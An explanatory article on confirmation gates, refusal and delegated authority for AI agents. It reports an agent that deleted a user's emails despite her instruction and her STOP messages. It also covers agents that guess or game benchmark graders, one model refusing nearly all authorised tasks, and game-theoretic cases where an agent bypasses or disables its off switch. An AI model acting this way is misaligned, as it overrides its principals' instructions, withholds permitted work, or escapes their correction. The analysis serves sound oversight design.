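# Human confirmation and refusal in autonomous systems that work across organisations

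## What it means to confirm or halt

Some automated systems can place an order or move money without a person carrying out the step. A confirm-or-halt design requires such a system to get approval from a person or body entitled to give it before taking an action with serious consequences, and to stop if it does not. The point where the system waits is a confirmation gate, and the person or body who answers there is the approver. An approver has legitimate authority if law, contract or an organisation's own rules entitle them to decide on that particular action. Holding a password that would make the action happen does not give someone this authority.

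Vehicles and aircraft have long needed designs that let a person confirm or halt an action. The newer case is software that runs on a language model and acts across several organisations' systems, where one organisation may give little weight to another's approval.

### From two keys to software agents

Requiring a second person's approval is an old precaution. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their principles for secure systems, arguing that a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock that needs one. They pointed to bank safe-deposit boxes and to the rule that two people must give the command before a nuclear weapon fires. Businesses similarly set signature limits, which let a manager commit the firm up to a certain sum but require another signature above it. David Clark and David Wilson brought the commercial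 practice into computer security in 1987 as "separation of duty". In their purchasing example, a person who can authorise an order, record the delivery and release the payment can pay a company that does not exist.

These rules assume that somebody is present at the moment of signing. Contract law has not required this for some time. Under West Virginia's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, the state's version of a uniform American law from 1999, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. But the software that placed orders in 1999 mostly followed fixed rules, each written by a person.

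*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes early language-model systems such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and observations of the results, and Toolformer, which learned when to call other software. Anthropic later introduced the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, to connect models to tools, and Google announced Agent2Agent in 2025 so that one agent could hand work to another. Both protocols now allow for a human answer. A tool's server can send the user a question, which the user may accept, reject or cancel, and an Agent2Agent task can wait in an "input-required" state. However, these features don't determine who gives the answer. Zhu and Cai find that neither protocol establishes trustworthy delegation, where delegation means granting limited authority to act on another's behalf.

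### Advice, action and the commit point

There is no settled definition of an agent. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singaporean regulator IMDA says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a simpler definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where an agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents.

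A model's tools determine whether it advises or acts. A model that writes "you should reorder infusion pumps" has given advice, and nothing changes until a reader acts on it. If the same output goes to an ordering system, it becomes an order. Because the model may be identical in both cases, Zhu and Cai treat the configured system as the unit of study, which includes the model, the software around it, the environment it interacts with and whoever delegated the task. They place delegated authority on a range from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the outside world.

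Reversibility matters because a halt can only stop an action that has not yet happened. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the boundary as the commit point, when an action executes and the tool can no longer revoke it unilaterally. An email reaches that point when the mail system accepts it for delivery, and a payment when the request captures it. Planning and submitting a request to a gate both come earlier. Afterwards, a recipient may agree to delete the message or a merchant may refund the money, but these are repairs that depend on someone else.

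Most agent actions seem to be reversible. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The sample covers one company's traffic, nearly half of it software engineering, and Claude classified the calls. Anthropic also had to judge each call alone, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking calls that together do something nobody would have permitted. Still, if the proportion is even roughly right, a system that asked for confirmation before every action would almost always be asking about steps that someone could undo.

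### An order for infusion pumps

In this invented example, a hospital group runs a purchasing agent that monitors stock and maintenance records. The agent finds that the group is short of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a set rate, and prepares an order for $180,000. The supplier takes orders through its own agent, and a bank will make the payment. Hospital policy requires two approvers for any purchase above $50,000.

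The purchase involves three organisational domains, each with its own people, systems and rules. The hospital group controls the purchasing agent and the two-approver policy, the supplier controls what its agent will accept, and the bank controls the release of money. The $50,000 threshold exists only in the hospital group's domain. An order arrives at the supplier with the hospital's credentials, but unless the two firms have arranged something more, the supplier's agent cannot tell whether two managers, one or none approved it. The agent may accept the order anyway, and under a statute like West Virginia's a contract could then exist without anyone at either firm having reviewed it. The rule on how contracts form does not by itself settle whether the purchasing agent had authority to bind the hospital.

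*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses "trust domain" for a zone in which administration, keys or updates fall under common control, so that whoever compromises one part controls the rest. A trust domain need not match a company or a machine, so boundaries inside the hospital matter too. If one administrator account can issue approvals in both managers' names, the hospital has only one check, even though its policy names two approvers.

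### The stages of a request

People often speak of an "approved" order as if it were a placed one. Wu and colleagues separate five stages, and the separation is useful even though their paper is a security company's preprint, without peer review, and offers an analysis rather than a test. In the pump order the stages look like this:

| Stage | In the pump order | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
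| Proposed | The purchasing agent prepares the order | The agent itself, or either approver |
| Approved or refused | The two approvers answer at the gate | Either approver, by refusing or by withdrawing a yes |
| Commanded | The hospital's system sends the order | The hospital, if a recall overtakes the order |
| Attempted | The order reaches the supplier's system | The supplier, by rejecting it |
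| Done | The supplier's agent accepts, and a contract exists | Nobody at the hospital acting alone |

Revocation means withdrawing an approval before it is used up or expires. Its timing matters because, as the table shows, a manager who has second thoughts can act alone at the second stage but needs the supplier's help at the fifth.

Under this scheme, an approved order can fail without contradiction, since the supplier may be out of pumps, and a refused purchase can still happen by another route. If the gate blocks the purchasing agent's order and a ward manager buys the same pumps by telephone, the refusal worked on the path it governed, but the hospital still has the pumps. Wu and colleagues call it a bypass when an action takes place without passing the boundary that was supposed to be final.

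Payment repeats the sequence, and the bank's release of funds is a second commit point. Wu and colleagues recommend modelling each of these steps separately, because a workflow that fails halfway may already have had effects. If the payment failed here, the hospital would still be bound by the contract and owe the money.

### Yes, no and no answer

A gate can receive approval, rejection, or no answer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, approval lets execution continue, rejection terminates it, and a timeout either terminates the action or holds it, as the organisation chooses. Both timeout options are fail-closed, meaning that a missing answer or a fault blocks the action. While it waits, the system should stay in a safe state, the condition that does least harm. For a purchase, that can be an unsent draft, but a safe state is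 harder to find for a car in moving traffic.

A refusal is an approver's decision not to allow an action. It differs from an abstention, in which the system itself pauses because it lacks information, evidence or permission. On the hospital's stock screen, both look the same as an unanswered request because no pumps are on order, but each case needs a different remedy. If the agent abstained because the supplier's quotation was missing, someone can find the quotation. If an approver refused, the order cannot go ahead unless the hospital changes it. If the second approver hasn't answered because they are on leave, the hospital needs someone else with the authority to answer.

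Khan spells out four guarantees that operators tend to assume come with the power to reject an action. No gated action in the run executes between the pause and the decision. A rejected action never executes. When work resumes, each action executes at most once. After the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing further from it takes effect. These expectations are reasonable, but none of the six widely used agent frameworks Khan tested met all four.

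The first way a design can fail is by letting an agent act without authority. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. That had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space, and the condensed version omitted her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. She sent "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, to no effect, and had to run to the computer. 404 Media, in *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, reported that she called it a "rookie mistake". It may have been, but the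 design made it easy to make, because her condition existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text and no separate mechanism blocked the deletions.

A design can also fail by stopping work that the right people have authorised. For example, if both managers approve the pumps but the gate loses one of the approvals, the wards do not get enough pumps. Khan acknowledges that his four conditions do not require every waiting action to get a decision eventually. They therefore do not prevent this failure, and even a gate that never opened would satisfy them.

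According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), too few confirmation prompts allow irreversible damage, while too many teach people to click "approve" by reflex. A gate that asks constantly can therefore both delay legitimate work and let bad actions through with a manager's approval.

### Approving an action, approving a rule, standing by to interrupt

Humans can control an autonomous system by deciding on each action, setting rules in advance, or supervising it with the power to intervene. The hospital's policy already combines the first two. A standing rule lets purchases below $50,000 go ahead with fewer than two approvers, while two people must review each order above that amount. IMDA gives a similar example for its level "agent operates, human approves", in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set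 amount.

Rules set in advance look attractive because they spare people repeated questions, and they can also be strict. In *AgenticOS* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose an operating system in which each agent must file a declaration before it starts, including which actions a human has to confirm, such as transferring funds. The agent has no means of doing anything the declaration omits.

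Ordinary users may not write firm rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group that set rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review.

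The participants wrote few rules that settled a question in advance, so this result does not show that rules themselves fail. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the moment of action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "ask" rules left these users no better protected, but because Yan compared three whole designs, the study cannot establish why people who had written rules then approved more.

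Under supervision with a power to interrupt, the system acts without prior approval and a person can stop it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, moved towards this arrangement as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise rather than a loss of attention, which is plausible for code because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version.

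Interruption works poorly for purchases. It has to arrive before the commit point and through a channel that works, and Yue's messages did neither for the emails she lost. If the supplier's agent accepts orders within a second, the pump order would already be a contract by the time a manager watching the purchasing agent on a screen saw it.

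## When the system must ask

The hospital group's purchasing agent uses a single number, the $50,000 threshold, to determine when to stop and ask. Designers can also base this decision on the type of action, whether anyone can undo it, or whether the agent has the information and permission it needs.

### Lists and thresholds

The simplest trigger is a list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an approval gate that compares each action with two lists. The system always blocks actions on the "deny" list, runs those on the "allow" list without asking, and sends everything else to a person. The hospital could deny changes to a supplier's bank details, allow stock queries, and keep orders off both lists so that they go to the managers. If it later gave the agent a new tool without adding it to either list, every use of that tool would also go to a person.

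A list that names only types of action puts a $200 order for tubing in the same category as a $180,000 order for pumps. A money threshold separates them but misses harm that has no price. The framework therefore sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish these two properties, as reversibility and criticality. An email to the supplier is irreversible but may be harmless, while an error in a stock record is easy to correct but could leave a ward without pumps if nobody notices it for a week. Finer categories catch more such cases, but somebody has to maintain them.

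Rules of this kind also fail to cover ambiguous requests. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to notice when a request breaks no rule but is unclear enough in context that the agent should challenge it or ask a human to verify it. They worry most about long chains of agents, where each agent can pass on a small misunderstanding because the request triggers no safety filter.

### The delegation envelope

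An order below the threshold can still be for the wrong pump, or rest on an out-of-date price list. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a trigger that tests for several such faults at once. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an institution authorises in advance, so that nobody has to approve each one. Without its time subscripts, the formula is:

D(K) = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

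A is the set of actions open to the agent, K is the set of rules written for the task, and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope only if it matches what the user meant (σ), rests on permitted evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π), and is within the agent's institutional authority (ι). The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, must ask if it is at the edge, and must abstain or escalate (pass the decision to someone with more authority) if it is outside.

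In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks an employee's flight because a vendor has moved a meeting. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must also work from the current travel policy and from airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may then hold a fare and draft a notification, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. It also asks for confirmation if the fare increase is close to the $200 cap.

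However, the formula doesn't define a range of borderline cases. An action either meets all four conditions or it doesn't. Under the example's written rules, a rise of $199 is within the limit and a rise of $201 is over it. An institution that wants the system to ask about a rise of $190 has to write a second, lower limit.

A probabilistic version is more useful where checking the conditions requires judgement, such as deciding which meeting the user meant. An action then belongs to the envelope if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold, which never falls as the action becomes more serious. The hospital might accept 90 per cent for tubing and require 99.9 per cent for pumps. This only works if the probabilities are sound, because an overconfident model would have a larger envelope than the hospital intended.

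If the set of available actions stays the same, stricter conditions can only shrink an envelope. But a new tool can enlarge it even while every written rule gets tighter. Armesto and Kolb also set a condition on whole sequences of actions, since permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Their paper is a conceptual framework with no new data, and both are executives at a company that builds agent software. They propose measures that would test the framework, including how often an agent acts without authority and how often it escalates something it could have done alone.

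### Three gaps and what to do about them

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes the Informed Abstention Framework. When an agent finds one of three gaps, it pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to recover.

A specification gap is a missing or ambiguous detail that the operation requires. If a user writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two people called Sarah, the agent cannot make a valid payment. It should ask which Sarah the user means and request any other required details that are missing, such as the reason for the bonus. For the pumps, the missing detail might be the model number.

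A verification gap occurs when the agent can't confirm something its next step depends on. The page it is reading may be out of date, or an earlier action may have returned no clear sign of success. The agent should run one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter. If the supplier's system never acknowledged the pump order, the agent should look the order up once rather than resend it, because resending could buy the pumps twice.

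An authority gap exists when the next step would create a commitment or make a high-impact change that nobody has clearly approved. The agent should prepare the step, state exactly what it will do, and ask for approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the organisation's policy to define which steps count as high impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and a user can talk it into treating a risky step as routine.

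Only the authority gap always needs an approver, since missing information, such as a pump's model number, can come from anyone who knows it. The framework also requires a record of each pause, including what was missing and what happened next. Without this record, an operator can't tell an agent that stopped correctly from one that crashed. The authority test assumes that approval is explicit and documented, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that some organisations give approval verbally or afterwards.

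### Why asking can pay

A gate costs time, so an agent that tries to be useful might seem to have a reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed when such an agent has a reason to wait for an answer instead. In their game a robot can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's goal is the human's benefit. The advantage of waiting over the best the robot can do alone is:

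Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and p(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A human who always decides correctly allows only good actions, so the average after waiting includes the gains and none of the losses. Waiting is then never worse than deciding alone, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

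Suppose the pump order is worth +10 to the hospital if the wards need the pumps, which has probability 0.6, and −20 if they don't. Placing the order without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping it is worth 0. If a perfect approver decides, the order goes ahead only when the wards need the pumps, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Real approvers make mistakes. If the approver gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the order is good or bad, asking is worth:

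0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This beats dropping the order only if e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An approver who decided by coin toss would reduce the value to −1.

That limit is high because the agent in the example is so unsure. If the order were good with probability 0.9, placing it without asking would be worth 7 and asking would be worth 9 − 11e, so the approver would have to err less than about 18 per cent of the time for asking to be better. At a probability of 0.99 the limit is about 2 per cent. A confident agent therefore has little reason to consult a fallible person, which is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced. Not asking is sensible when the confidence is justified, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

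The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less when more is at stake. This person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the approver would wrongly refuse the good pump order 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Asking would then be worth about 3.4.

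Making agents very unsure of everything for the sake of safety can make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What the result depends on

The argument that an agent has reason to check with a human approver holds only if the agent is built to pursue the approver's goals. The hospital's purchasing agent may be built that way, but the supplier's agent works for a firm that gains from the sale. The argument therefore doesn't show that the supplier's agent has any reason to check with the hospital's managers.

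The approver's answer must also depend on whether the action is good. If tired managers approve a fixed share of orders whatever they contain, asking is worth that share of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or dropping the order. The agent also needs a sound estimate of the approver's reliability. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an objection by Carey, who showed that an agent with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality can still resist correction. Observing the human's behaviour may not be enough to correct those assumptions. A manager who refuses a third of all orders could be careless or have strict standards, and the log of refusals looks the same in either case.

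The original game treats asking as free. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost for asking and another for stepping in. In its simplest case, the agent should ask only if:

b × (harm avoided − cost of stepping in) > cost of asking

where b is the probability, given what the agent has seen, that the human has reason to stop the action. Take the order that is good with probability 0.9, and suppose that stepping in costs 5. Then b is 0.1, and 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5, so asking pays only if the question itself costs less than 1.5. At a probability of 0.99 the limit is 0.15. This is a reason for the hospital to have a threshold at all, since the managers' time can cost more than the expected loss on a small, routine order.

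Another limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note is that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide whether to act.

The approver must also know enough to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has obtained code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

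| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an overall value of 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only on modern code, the overall value rises to 7/4. The best policy for both of them includes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and the agent's only goal is to help.

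If the agent could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In some of their games, giving the human more information makes the best agent defer less often.

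These results describe ideal agents that maximise expected value. An agent built on a language model may not choose this way, which is a reason to put the trigger in software outside the model.

### Testing the three gaps

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their framework on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel and server administration. The agent was supposed to pause in 120 hazardous scenarios, where something was missing, and to act in the other 24, where the user had explicitly authorised the action. They ran seven models under three conditions: without a policy on pausing, with a policy in the prompt, and with a software checkpoint that intercepted tool calls. The checkpoint looked for missing fields, used a separate model to judge whether the user had approved the action, and checked whether the action had taken effect.

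Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped or warned, then the percentage of authorised scenarios it completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 25.0 | 75.8 / 4.2 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
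| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 54.2 | 77.5 / 66.7 | 88.3 / 83.3 |

With the checkpoint, every model stopped or warned in 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous scenarios and completed 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks. The effect of putting the policy in the prompt varied by model. GPT-4o became so cautious that it completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models improved on both measures.

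The checkpoint software may account for less of the recovery than it appears to. The prompt in that condition also included an instruction to proceed without asking again if the user had already approved. The policy-only prompt lacked this instruction, which addresses the fault that made GPT-4o unusable. The baseline prompt was not neutral either, since it included the words "Do not delay." A fair comparison would have kept the prompt wording the same and changed only the software.

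In the hazardous scenarios, the check on whether an action had taken effect ran after the action, but its warnings counted as blocks, so the score overstates what the design prevented. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining tenth or so of cases to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool. If they are right, no hazardous action took place in those cases, and the score understates safety. They call the evaluation preliminary, and with only 24 authorised scenarios, one task changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

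### Fixed rules on an airline's bookings

Some triggers need no judgement from a model. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested fixed rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the booking database ended up wrong without any error message.

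Reddy and colleagues placed four gates in front of the tools. Each gate read the proposed change and the database, then allowed the change or rejected it with a reason. The gates never asked a person, so the experiment tested whether fixed rules can find the right moment to stop, but did not test how well a human would then decide. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

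They also checked each rejection against the benchmark's reference solution to measure precision, the share of a gate's rejections that were correct. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not in the main test.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
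| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and it was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate. It worked even in a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs of that task, while agents without gates succeeded in at most 1 of 16. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, which shows that a consistent rule can still encode the policy badly.

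A correct rejection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five times. The gates were also fail-open, so if one crashed, the change went ahead. That suits an experiment on task success, but a hospital would probably want a broken gate to block a $180,000 order.

The benefit of gates depends on what the tools already check. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools reject many forbidden requests, the success rate was 62.5 per cent without gates and 57.8 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the airline gates raised success from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so performance on new tasks is uncertain.

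*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different gate for the same airline policy. The gate raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 0.39 to 0.54, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy.

Their main experiment is closer to the hospital's case. An agent had to carry out each step of a procurement plan once, in the right order, and only on request. Given only the conversation, the larger model completed 38 per cent of the episodes without error. An accurate checklist of finished steps raised this to 55 per cent, explicit instructions at each turn to 84 per cent, and a gate that blocked wrong steps to 98 per cent. In one episode, the model acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then booked it again. When the model reasoned before each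 turn, the gate's advantage over instructions was no longer significant. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text that a task was due, the smaller model did worse when the gate's decisions were enforced than when it had no help.

### Scores that reward guessing

Agents may also proceed too readily because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose an agent lacks a record number and can guess it correctly with probability g. If a benchmark gives one point for a completed task and nothing otherwise, guessing earns g points on average. Stopping to ask earns nothing if the benchmark counts the task as incomplete. To maximise its score, the agent should therefore guess, however poor its chances are.

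Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive "compliance bias" and find it in several well-known benchmarks. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader compares only the final state of the table, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as much as one that checks first. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent can run out while verifying something. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that some graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

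Scoring can also reward an agent for doing nothing. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38 per cent on the original τ-bench, more than GPT-4o, because the grader checked whether the result matched and not how the agent had reached it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose pairing each hazardous scenario with an authorised version of the same action and reporting both results, since an agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on the hazardous scenarios alone.

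Giving credit for a justified pause would change when guessing is the agent's better option. If a correct guess earned one point, a wrong guess lost one point and a justified pause earned half a point, guessing would score g − (1 − g) on average, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. Guessing would then score higher than pausing only when g was above 75 per cent.

Training can create the same incentive before any benchmark does. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and models trained on their ratings learn to give such answers. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that this affects what agents do as well as what models write, but their experiment didn't train any models, so it can't confirm this.

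*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats asking as something an agent can learn. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case with one decision and a human who always oversees. But in the broader game, the agent's reason to ask comes from its training rewards and doesn't require built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. The agent can learn to defer when the risk is high and act alone when it is low, provided the rewards reflect the real consequences of each choice. Such rewards may be hard to design, because an unnecessary question annoys a user at once, while it can take months for anyone to trace the trouble caused by an unauthorised order back to the agent.

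## Whose confirmation counts

An agent that stops at the right moment must still ask someone with the authority to decide. The hospital's policy requires two approvers for the pumps, but the policy alone can't stop other people from producing two approvals. Whether they can depends on who is entitled to answer, who can log in as an approver, and who could get the order sent without asking anyone.

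### Entitlement, credentials and power

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu write that an automated system has no legitimate authority of its own and can exercise only what someone entitled to decide has granted it. Wu and colleagues instead use "authority" to mean a trust domain's ability to change what can happen, which is better called power because it doesn't depend on anyone there having a right to make the change.

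A system accepts a credential, such as a password or a signed token, as evidence of authority. Bucci and Lu point out that a credential usually captures only part of the original grant. The purchasing agent's token might permit it to order from this supplier, when the hospital meant it to order only replacements for failed equipment. An order for a ward about to close would pass the technical check, although nobody at the hospital had authorised it.

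Entitlement, credentials and power can belong to different people:

| Person | Entitled to approve the pumps | Can log in as an approver | Can get the order sent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two managers | Yes, as one of two | Yes | No |
| A manager with a locked account | Yes, as one of two | No | No |
| An assistant who knows one manager's password | No | Yes | No |
| An administrator who can reset both managers' accounts | No | Yes, after a reset | Yes |

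Professional norms and the fear of dismissal restrain an administrator, but software running with the same rights may have no comparable restraint. Bucci and Lu warn that where access controls are missing or incomplete, automated systems act to the limits of what they can do.

### Forms of delegation

The managers can't answer every question, so the hospital has to delegate some decisions to the agent. Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish six forms of delegation in *Overlaying Governance*.

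| Form | Limit | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None beyond the delegator's own permissions | The agent acts as the head of purchasing in every system |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | The agent may order tubing but not equipment |
| Conditional | A test that must hold at the time | The agent may order only from inside the hospital's network |
| Time-limited | A start or expiry time | The agent may order until the end of the month |
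| Limited in depth | The number of times a recipient may pass it on | The agent may hand price comparison to a second agent, which may not hand it on |
| Group, or n-of-m | Agreement by n people out of m | Two of five eligible managers must agree |

An organisation can combine these limits, for example by letting the agent order tubing until the end of the month. Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre, argue that ordinary access tokens suit such arrangements badly because their contents stay fixed after issue. Their design instead checks each request against a current record of who has delegated what to whom. An agent gets access only if it belongs to two groups at once:

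permitted agents = agents with a delegation from an entitled person ∩ agents active in the right part of the organisation

In one example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may view a folder belonging to the engineering department because Bob may view it and the agent has an active session in that department. If the hour runs out, or someone removes the session from engineering, the agent drops out of one of the groups its access depends on and can no longer view the folder. The delegation chain has to start with a person who may use the folder, so Bob can't give the agent access that he lacks.

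Approval by several people is harder to express this way. The rule language has no general way to count, so a trusted component must check that enough people have agreed before the delegation enters the record. Ibrahim and Li also assume that the engine that checks requests runs in one central trust domain. A "two of five managers" rule at the hospital would therefore be only as reliable as whoever controls the component and the engine.

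Agents create further risks when they pass authority on. Bucci and Lu describe chains in which each participant grants slightly more than the task needs, until the last one holds far more than the original delegator intended. A depth limit shortens the chain, but the hospital also needs each grant to be narrower than the one before it. If the software can't express a narrower grant, people may share their passwords instead, which makes it hard to tell who acted.

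### When the records and the organisation disagree

All of these forms start from a record of who is entitled to delegate, and that record may be wrong. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that a company represents itself in at least five ways: its roles and informal influence, its business vocabulary, its formal processes, its software permissions, and its picture of the outside world. Different teams maintain these representations, which can become inconsistent about who decides.

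Shariff illustrates this with a constructed case about price discounts. A country manager at a consumer goods company may approve discounts of up to 10 per cent of list price. The regional commercial director must approve anything larger, and finance must also sign discounts above 25 per cent.

The director is new, and sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor, who has moved to a job with no authority over prices. Nobody has updated the pricing system, so it still accepts the predecessor's approval and would block the director's. Staff often approve urgent deals by telephone or email and complete the official record later, which hides the real order of events. The effect on profit appears only after the sale, so whoever approves a discount may not know what it will cost.

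The departments also calculate discounts from different prices. Sales uses the list price, while Finance uses the invoice price after standard terms. If the list price is $100 and the invoice price is $90, a reduction of $9.50 is 9.5 per cent for Sales and about 10.6 per cent for Finance, so the departments disagree about whether the director needs to approve it.

People can work around such mismatches because they know their colleagues. An agent that takes its permissions from the pricing system would reject the director's approval and have no way of noticing the mistake.

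Shariff proposes a score, the DNA-Coefficient, for the gap between who has authority on paper and who has it in practice. Investigators would compare a year of recorded approvals with the related emails, map who communicates with whom, and ask staff whom they would really consult. People from the business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm the score before anyone used it. An agent could then look up the score and escalate a decision when the gap was large. Shariff has not yet tested the method.

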